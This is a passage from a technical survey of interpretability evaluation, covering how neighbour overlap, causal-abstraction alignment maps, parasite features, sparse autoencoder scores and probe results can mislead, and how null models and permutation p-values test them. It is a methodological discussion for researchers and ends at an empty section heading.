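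The surviving local agreement also has a weakness, because what counts as "local" depends on the number of examples. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be other vehicles, because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the nearest neighbours in a vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 examples to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of examples. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but not fine detail, and that the agreement surviving calibration is coarse.

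Some decline in neighbour overlap is unavoidable, since a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as examples are added. To see how much, Shi and colleagues compared different kinds of model pairs on 256 to 16,384 pictures. Overlap due to chance alone would halve with each doubling of the number of examples. Each doubling reduced overlap by about a third between a vision model and a language model, about 14% between two vision models, and less than 1% between two copies of a language model trained from different random seeds.

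## Matching a network to an algorithm with unrestricted maps

Similarity scores compare activations without testing how later layers use them. Causal abstraction tests this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. To find the right activations to change, the analyst usually trains a map that transforms them. If this map can be any invertible function, it can carry out the algorithm itself, so even a network that does not use the algorithm can get a perfect score.

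### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes two variables, *left* (whether the first pair matches) and *right* (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether they are equal.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but replaces one variable with its value from another input, the source.

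| | Objects | *left* | *right* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A, B C | true | false | false |
| Source | D E, F F | false | true | false |
| Base with the source's *left* | | false | false | true |

Each input gives "false" on its own, but the combination gives "true". If the network computes *left*, the analyst should be able to get "true" by copying some part of its activations from the source to the base. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. When both answers are equally common, guessing scores about 50%.

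The analyst looks for that part with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for *left*. Each swap then takes four steps:

1. Run the base and the source through the network up to the chosen layer.
2. Apply φ to both sets of activations.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for *left* with the source's.
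4. Apply the inverse of φ and run the rest of the network.

### From single neurons to rotations

The simplest map is the identity, φ(h) = h. Using it assumes that individual neurons hold the variable, but a network can spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose true is 1 and false is −1, and a layer's two neurons hold *left* − *right* and *left* + *right*. The base then has activations (2, 0) and the source (−2, 0). Copying the first neuron turns the base into the source, and copying the second changes nothing, so the answer stays "false" either way.

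Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates √2·*left* and √2·*right*. If the analyst copies the first coordinate and rotates back, the activations become (0, −2). These are the activations for two pairs that don't match, so the network correctly outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search, the usual method, learns such a rotation by gradient descent. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and adjusts the rotation until the outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. The analyst then measures IIA on new swaps. A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions in the activations. Researchers disagree about whether networks store all their variables this way, so some want more flexible maps.

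### A perfect match for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when φ can be any invertible function. They proved that some map then gives a perfect match between a network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The injectivity proofs for language models support this for transformers.
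- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer, without ties.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, which are the swaps that researchers use in practice.

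A small case shows how the proof works. If each of the four objects can only be A or B, there are 16 possible inputs, numbered 1 to 16. In a layer with two neurons, φ can send the activations for input i to the point (i, i). Either coordinate then identifies the whole input, so it determines *left* and every other variable.

The analyst assigns the first coordinate to *left* and swaps in the value from source j, which gives (j, i). If j and i differ, no input produces this point, so the analyst can choose where the inverse of φ sends it. The analyst works out the algorithm's answer from j and i, then picks unused activations for which the network gives that answer. Unused ones are always available because activations close enough to these give the same answer, so φ stays invertible. The general proof repeats this layer by layer, and uses real numbers as labels because there are more of them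 than there are inputs.

The inverse of φ is therefore a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. Of the 256 pairs of base and source, 240 have two different inputs, and the table supplies the answers for these. The network's own ability matters only in the 16 cases where the base and source are the same. Even a network that got all 16 inputs wrong could reach an IIA of 240/256, or 94%, if it met the other assumptions. With n equally likely inputs, the figure is 1 − 1/n.

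The theorem determines only the highest IIA that an unrestricted search over maps could reach. A badly chosen map can still give a low score on any network. By contrast, the architecture forces the TCAV score before a linear output layer to be 0 or 1 for any concept vector. The trivial value of IIA therefore depends on which maps the analyst allows as well as on the architecture.

### Maps that training can find

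The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent may not find it. Sutter and colleagues tested three kinds of map on a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which solved the equality task with over 99% accuracy. The maps were the identity, a linear map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and a RevNet, a neural network with exactly invertible layers.

The identity map generally had the lowest IIA. With the linear map, IIA for *left* and *right* fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests the variables are easier to find earlier in the network. With the RevNet, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so this difference disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs.

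The RevNet failed on one algorithm, whose only variable is a copy of the first object. IIA stayed near 50%, although a perfect map should exist according to the theorem. The RevNet probably had too little capacity, since it reached over 99% on its training data with 1,000 swaps but no more than 55% with 1.28 million. The network appeared to meet the injectivity assumption, since 1.28 million inputs all produced different activations.

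The second experiment used language models and sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a pen. Ben gave it to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The algorithm has one variable, whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name. Of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models had a lower IIA after training than before.

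The theorem does not cover these untrained models because it assumes that the network solves the task. The lookup-table argument explains why they can still score well. However, a non-linear map does not always produce a high IIA. Among five versions of the largest model with different random seeds, one learned the task but still had a poor IIA with the non-linear map, perhaps because the map's training went badly.

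The strongest evidence that a high IIA can be misleading comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a particular algorithm. In the task, a, b and c record whether each of three pairs of objects matches. The correct answer is "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is logically equivalent to "b and (a or c)" but uses different intermediate variables.

| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
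|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | The same | about 100% | about 100% |
| (a and b) or (b and c) | b and (a or c) | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| b and (a or c) | The same | about 100% | about 100% |
| b and (a or c) | (a and b) or (b and c) | about 65% | about 100% |

The linear map correctly identified the algorithm in both networks, at the layer where the researchers had built it in. The non-linear map could not distinguish between the two algorithms.

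### Limits on the map

The table supports the most common reply, which is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. It does mention small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences using clearly non-linear representations. If a large model did the same, a linear map could miss the variable. A method that assumes linear storage also can't show that the storage is linear.

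Comparing maps offers some indirect evidence about which to trust. As the largest Pythia model learned to complete the sentences, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer RevNet's IIA was nearly 100% from the start. This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

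Another reply is that a map should work on inputs unlike those used to train it, which a lookup table cannot do. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the random model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where the linear map did reasonably well.

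This test is useful, but it rules out only maps that memorise. A flexible map can also learn a general rule that works on new inputs. That probably happened in the task with three pairs, where the non-linear map matched the wrong algorithm even though the test objects were new random vectors.

Analysts can also penalize complex maps, as researchers have proposed for probes. To reach a high IIA, the largest Pythia model needed a RevNet with several layers when its weights were random, but only one layer after training. The complexity needed for a high IIA therefore reflects something about training that IIA alone does not. But researchers have not agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and the earlier debate about probes did not settle this either.

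### Parasite features

Linear maps are too simple to contain the theorem's lookup table, but they can still connect unrelated parts of a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this requires only two directions in the activations. Inputs with and without some property must differ along one direction, and moving the activations along the other must change the output.

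Suppose one neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. A second neuron controls the verb, which is "is" when the neuron is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so this neuron is −1 for both. Now consider the linear map

φ(gender, number) = (gender, number − gender).

The coordinates are (−1, 0) for "man" and (1, −2) for "woman". Copying the first coordinate from "woman" to "man" gives (1, 0). The inverse map recovers the number by adding the two coordinates. The number is now 1, so the verb changes to "are". The opposite swap gives a number of −3 and the verb "is". Swaps between subjects of the same gender change nothing. The swaps therefore support an algorithm in which gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the network never uses gender.

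Rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions, because they cannot amplify a difference. In this example, a rotation can move the second neuron by at most half the distance between the genders, from −1 to 0, which is the boundary between the verbs. If the genders were at −3 and 3, the neuron could reach 2 and the verb would change.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested this on language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Qwen2-1.5B, swapping gender with this map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 in the best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps multiplied the odds by about 12, so ordinary rotations may have picked out a parasite feature there. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar map let the topic of a review (food or entertainment) control whether the model classified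 it as positive.

These algorithms are implausible, but the same problem affects a plausible one. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one hypothesis, from an interpretability benchmark, is that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If so, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

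To check this result, the researchers trained maps that used the same difference in carrying to change the sum by any number from 1 to 9. Every map reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Since a carry should never change a sum by 7, success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the variable. Removing the two coordinates from the activations also lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8%, though this is less conclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model might also store a carry in a non-linear form that these maps cannot detect.

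Another warning sign is a right angle between the direction that separates the inputs and the direction that controls the output. The two directions were perpendicular in the gender and carry experiments, but for a genuine variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, the direction that separated the inputs also controlled the verb. Makelov and colleagues had earlier argued that a swap is misleading if it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Critics replied that a genuine variable can lie partly along such a direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead call a feature parasitic when its two directions are causally unrelated, but they define this only informally. An analyst can use grammar to decide whether gender and verb number are related, but needs further experiments, such as the changes of 1 to 9, to judge a carry in addition.

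## Sparse autoencoder scores on random networks and random dictionaries

Interchange interventions test a variable the analyst proposed in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead searches a layer's activations for candidate variables, and often returns tens of thousands. That is too many to check by hand, so researchers rely on automatic scores. No known theorem determines the values of these scores, so the evidence against them comes from experiments with random networks and partly random autoencoders.

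### Splitting activations into latents

A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in the activations and only a few concepts are present at a time. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of latents h, and its decoder rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction per latent:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

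Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most latents at zero. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the decoder's directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third direction also rebuild x exactly, but with a penalty of 5λ, which gives a lower loss. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

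The usual reconstruction score is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction gives a score of 1, and always returning the mean gives 0.

### Scoring a latent's description

An auto-interpretability score measures how well a description in words predicts when a latent is active.

1. A language model reads the texts on which the latent is most active and describes what they have in common.
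2. A second model, the judge, receives the description and some new texts.
3. The score compares the judge's predictions with the latent's actual activity.

In the original version, called simulation, the judge predicts how active the latent is on each piece of text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two cheaper versions. In detection, the judge picks the texts that activate the latent. In fuzzing, the judge sees examples with either the activating tokens or the wrong tokens marked, and decides which markings fit the description. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated the cost of interpreting 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

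Researchers often summarise the judge's answers as the probability that it ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. All three versions depend only on when a latent is active. They do not test whether the latent affects the network's output, or whether the network had to learn anything to produce the latent.

### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each TopK SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, with 32 active at a time. They compared five variants of each network and scored 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE by fuzzing.

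In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random variants overlapped, while the scores of a control given noise as input stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The paper also lists individual scores for two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers of this model. The last column averages these 16 scores.

| Variant | What is random | Mean fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
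| Trained | Nothing | 0.85 |
| Re-randomised, except embeddings | All weights except the token vectors at the input and output | 0.87 |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | All weights | 0.87 |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | 0.84 |
| Control | Each token's input vector, drawn afresh every time the token appears | 0.49 |

Re-randomising replaces each trained weight matrix with random weights that have the same mean and variance. The reconstruction scores of these variants were closer to those of the trained network than the step-0 variant's scores were. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the overall size of the weights changes during training.

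The auto-interpretability score also depended only weakly on the quality of the SAE. In the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with twice as many latents as activations, and four latents active at a time, reconstructed the activations much less well than the larger SAEs but had similar auto-interpretability scores.

### Latents that fire on one token

The likely explanation is that random layers preserve each token's identity. A random embedding still gives the word "tasks" the same vector every time it appears. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can find them again. Residual connections also help because they carry each token's vector forward.

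Latents that fire on a single word or symbol are the easiest to describe. In the re-randomised networks, a latent in layer 24 fired on "vegetables" and scored 0.960, and one in layer 28 fired on the ampersand and scored 1.000. The control breaks the link between a token and its vector, and its scores fall to chance even though its weights are trained.

Some descriptions scored well but appeared to be wrong. One latent fired on the fragment "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". The language model described it as "polite expressions of gratitude", and this description scored 0.946. The standard fuzzing procedure shows the judge five examples at once, so the judge may have relied on several having the same fragment marked. The latent may also fire on words of thanks that do not appear in the published examples.

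In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already found such latents in a one-layer model with shuffled weights. Many fired on single tokens such as "file" or "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

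Random networks may also make activations sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the outputs. The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was almost the same whether the inputs were sparse combinations of features or plain Gaussian noise. Passing word vectors through a random network improved the trade-off. These toy experiments make both explanations plausible, but the control shows that sparsity alone isn't enough for a high auto-interpretability score.

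The number of latents may help explain why the gap between trained and random networks narrowed in larger models. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs had 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest, so only the larger SAEs could have a separate latent for every token. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because scores in the 160-million-parameter model stayed about the same when Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents eightfold.

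Researchers still use the score as evidence of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for neurons in a network with enforced sparsity, compared with 0.605 for a dense network with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense network with the same width. This is good evidence that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. Showing that the described features are learned would also require the trained sparse network to outscore a sparse network with random weights.

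### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate trained from random networks. For each latent, they took the texts that activated it most, calculated the share of its total activation that fell on each token, and computed the entropy of these shares. The entropy is zero if the latent fires on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

Entropy increased with depth in the trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random networks. The 16 published latents per variant show the same pattern when the three random variants are combined.

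| Variant | Score, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Score, layers 20–28 | Entropy, layers 20–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Control | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

In the late layers, the random networks' latents scored higher than the trained network's. There are only six trained latents in each group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But its direction fits the explanation above, because abstract latents are harder to describe than single-word latents. An average score can therefore fall as a network learns more.

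High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, since the control had it too. The distinctive latents in the trained network fired on many different tokens (high entropy) in a way that a description could predict (high scores). In the random networks, latents with higher entropy generally had lower scores.

Token entropy also misses some learned latents. Bricken and colleagues found one that fires on "the" in mathematical text, and a larger dictionary contained over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The network has to process the surrounding text to compute such a latent, yet the latent's token entropy is close to zero.

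### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally, which tests whether a high score requires a trained network. To test whether it requires a trained dictionary, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE.

They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

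- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but the cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so the SAE can learn only the thresholds at which latents fire and the decoder's directions.

The main tests applied sparse autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. The table shows explained variance and two other common scores. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact about a city, such as its country, and checks whether other facts stay the same. The figures are for BatchTopK, a variant of the TopK design.

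| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues measured auto-interpretability as the judge's accuracy on 200 latents per SAE. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) rescored a different SAE five times with different random seeds and estimated that a difference below 0.016 could be noise, a threshold that the 0.02 gap barely exceeds.

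Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. Across three layers and two designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. No single baseline achieves all of the headline figures, which use the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing and the frozen decoder for sparse probing.

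The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a layer with 2,304 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align with a real feature far more closely than a random direction typically does. Even with a minimum cosine of 0.95, explained variance was 0.69, compared with 0.43 when the same kind of random decoder was fully frozen. Small adjustments to the directions evidently contain much of what the SAE learns.

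The frozen encoder is a stricter test of auto-interpretability because the score depends only on when latents fire. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so random directions in a trained network's activations can be described, but much less reliably than learned ones.

The causal editing score averages the success of the intended change with the preservation of other facts, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first, 1 on the second and 0.5 overall. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of 0.000 and still scored 0.485. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.53 there, and 0.51 in a later layer of Gemma. The similar scores for frozen and trained SAEs in those layers mainly show that neither could edit facts well. The results from layer 12 are more informative because the trained SAE scored well above 0.5.

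In the two experiments, explained variance clearly separates trained dictionaries from frozen ones but often fails to separate trained networks from random ones. It measures how well an SAE fits a set of activations, regardless of what produced them.

### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each example. The SAEs had the right number of latents and sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was at least 0.8.

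When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3. TopK, the fourth design, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

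A rough calculation shows why good reconstruction doesn't require the right features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. If an encoder could repeat this choice 20 times, each time on the remainder, about 0.88²⁰, or 8%, of the squared length would be left. A dictionary with none of the true features could therefore explain roughly 90% of the variance. Real encoders choose all their latents in one step and do worse, but a wrong dictionary could clearly still explain 71%.

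TopK SAEs succeeded on the artificial test, so the other designs' failure is not inherent to SAEs. That success did not extend to Gemma, where frozen TopK SAEs also came close to the trained one. Heap and colleagues also used TopK, so the overlap they found is not limited to the designs that failed the artificial test.

Auto-interpretability cannot be tested on artificial features, because they have no meaning in language for a judge to describe. Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of the latents could also give repeatable scores, so low noise doesn't make up for the lack of this test.

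### Chess models and effects on the output

Both groups say they are criticizing the scores, not judging SAEs. Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* mostly agreed. One expected good SAEs to find much worse latents in random networks than in real ones, and another gave the example of a latent that tracks position in the text. Heap and colleagues add that a random network does perform a simple computation, preserving the structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation correctly.

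Scores based on a known answer can distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used a model trained on transcripts of 16 million chess games. The model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Coverage measures how well single latents classify properties of the board, and board reconstruction measures how well highly precise latents predict the whole position. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the results.

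| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Heap and colleagues think the data explain the contrast with their own results, because useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way most words are. The scores also have different requirements. A piece's position depends on the whole game so far, so a latent that fires on one token cannot reveal it. The random network also does well on properties that follow from the surface of the transcript. Probes on it reached 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number.

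Language has no equivalent of the chessboard to check latents against, but analysts can test how a latent affects the output. SAE training doesn't use the later layers, so Bricken and colleagues argue that sensible effects on the output must come from the network and not from the text. They gave a language model each latent's description and asked which tokens the latent should make more likely. The language model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for single neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. When they held a latent at a high value, the network generated text that matched the description.

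## Analytic checks, null models and randomisation tests

Exposing the weakness of sparse autoencoder scores took experiments, but a short calculation would have been enough for most of the other scores. A calculation takes less work than an experiment and also gives the conditions under which the problem occurs, so it makes sense to do the calculation first.

### Calculations to do first

The analyst can begin by writing out the function from the measured layer to the output and substituting it into the definition of the score. If this function is affine, the gradient is constant and a TCAV score reduces to the sign of one dot product. If the next step is layer normalisation, the output does not depend on the length of the activation vector, so gradient times input sums to zero.

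It also helps to check which changes to the activations, such as rescaling, rotation or any invertible linear map, leave the score the same. This check would have exposed the failure of canonical correlations on layers with more neurons than the dataset has examples.

It also helps to work out the expected score for unrelated data, such as k/(n − 1) for neighbour overlap. A linear probe with d activations and a constant can fit any labels on up to d + 1 training examples, unless their activations are arranged in a special way, such as three lying on one line. The standard BERT model has 768 activations per token, so a probe trained on 300 sentences can reach 100% accuracy on them even if the labels are random. Only its accuracy on new sentences is informative.

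If the analyst searches for the best layer or the best alignment map, the calculation has to cover the best result of the search.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested every voxel (a small cube of the scan) separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and found voxels in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. At a threshold of 5%, about one voxel in twenty passes by chance. Hartman's interactive notebook, *Dead Salmons of Interpretability*, demonstrates this with thousands of simulated voxels of pure noise.

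In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. They averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence, then tested whether each principal component of these averages correlated with the sentence being positive or negative. Some did at p < 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to reach that threshold, although it accounts for only 1.3% of the variance.

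Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests and do not expect these correlations to survive one. If an analyst tests 50 components in each of 12 layers at a threshold of 0.05, about 30 of the 600 tests pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, which requires a correlation of about 0.23.

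A correction does not help when a random network contains useful information. Random layers preserve word identity, as the autoencoder experiments suggested, and a word like "awful" predicts a negative review. In that case, the analyst has to compare the trained network with something other than chance.

### Which null answers which question

A null model removes the structure that a claim is about and keeps as much of the rest as possible. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt complained that interpretability researchers rarely specified null and alternative outcomes. They also warned that an evocative picture can create a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. Several null models exist for neural networks, and they test different claims.

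| Null model | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights reinitialised | Everything the network learned | Does the score require training? |
| Blocks reinitialised, token embeddings kept | Learning after the embeddings | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| One block reinitialised | What that block learned | Does the score depend on this block? |
| Labels shuffled | The link between examples and labels | Would arbitrary labels score as well? |
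| Inputs replaced by noise or other examples | The content of the inputs | Does the score depend on these inputs? |
| Activations rotated at random | The special role of single neurons | Do individual neurons matter, or only directions? |
| Early checkpoint | Later training | When did the score rise? |
| Random parts of the same network | The choice of parts | Are these parts special? |

A null model is useless if it leaves the score unchanged by construction. For example, rotating two neurons' activations from (4, 0) to about (2.8, 2.8) spreads a concept over both neurons, which matters for a claim about single neurons. But an ordinary linear probe performs equally well before and after the rotation, so comparing its scores cannot test that claim.

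A null hypothesis can also be so unrealistic that rejecting it means little. The usual null hypothesis for TCAV, as given in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023), is that half of the examples have positive sensitivity. That hypothesis is unrealistic even for a random classifier when TCAV is applied just before a linear output layer.

Most of these null models take little compute. Méloux and colleagues note that random rotations, reinitialising one block and shuffling a probe's labels each need at most one new forward pass per input. Shuffling the labels before training the network, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps, takes much more compute.

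### From null scores to a p-value

Suppose the analyst has one observed score and B scores from null models. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one)/(B + 1).

For example, a probe might reach an accuracy of 0.74 on a trained network. The analyst trains the same kind of probe on each of 99 reinitialised networks, and three of these probes reach at least 0.74. The p-value is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it would be in the top four at most 4% of the time.

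The added ones count the observed score. Many programs leave them out and return a p-value of zero when no null score reaches the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, point out that a test that goes through every permutation can never return zero, because the original order is one of the permutations, and that sampling only some of them cannot provide stronger evidence. They estimate that most published permutation p-values are too low by about one divided by the number of permutations. Zeros are most harmful in multiple testing, because multiplying a p-value by 10,000 to correct for 10,000 tests leaves a zero unchanged.

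More shuffles do not always allow a smaller p-value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the sampled permutations are effectively different from one another and from the original order. Two positive and two negative examples allow only six different labellings, so a valid p-value cannot fall below 1/6.

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability: under the null hypothesis, swapping the observed score with any null score must leave their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose 300 sentences come from 30 reviews, ten from each, and all sentences from a review share a label. A probe may rely on the film's title instead of the sentiment. Shuffling the 300 labels individually destroys this shortcut, so the probe can score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones even if it hasn't detected sentiment. The analyst should shuffle labels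 between whole reviews, and keep each review entirely in the training set or the test set.

Comparing a trained network with reinitialised ones tests whether it is exchangeable with them, so a low p-value shows only that it differs from them in some way. The difference might be only in the overall size of the weights, unless the random weights have the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

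The number of null models also limits how many tests the analyst can run. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 null models and 0.0099 with 100. If the analyst tests 12 layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0042, and reaching it takes at least 239 null models. The analyst can use fewer by running a single test on each network's highest score over all layers, as in the calibration of similarity scores.

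### Effect sizes in trained and random networks

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised ones in three tasks. For sentiment, they used the standard BERT model and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. The gap did widen in later layers, and a p-value does not measure the size of a gap. The non-significant result makes this probe's accuracy weak evidence that BERT learned something about sentiment, but does not show that it learned nothing.

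For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing. Much part-of-speech information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that BERT's other layers lack it.

In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised the blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained network's last layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, although the researchers describe the improvement as slight. With 100 null models, the p-value would be 0.0099 at either 3 or 25 standard deviations. The number of standard deviations also depends on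 how much the random networks vary. If their explained variance had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, 25 standard deviations would be a gain of 5 points. The analyst should therefore report the gain as well.

The overlap between observed and null results is another measure of effect size. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used it to test whether OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, can tell real data from noise. The agent answered questions about datasets on a scale from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". The researchers ran it repeatedly on each dataset and on copies in which they had shuffled every column independently. On one dataset its mean answer was 55.8, significantly above the midpoint (p = 0.002), but its answers for the real and shuffled data overlapped by 28%, above the researchers' chosen limit of 20%. The test against the midpoint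 could not detect this overlap because it did not use the shuffled data.

### Matching the test to the case

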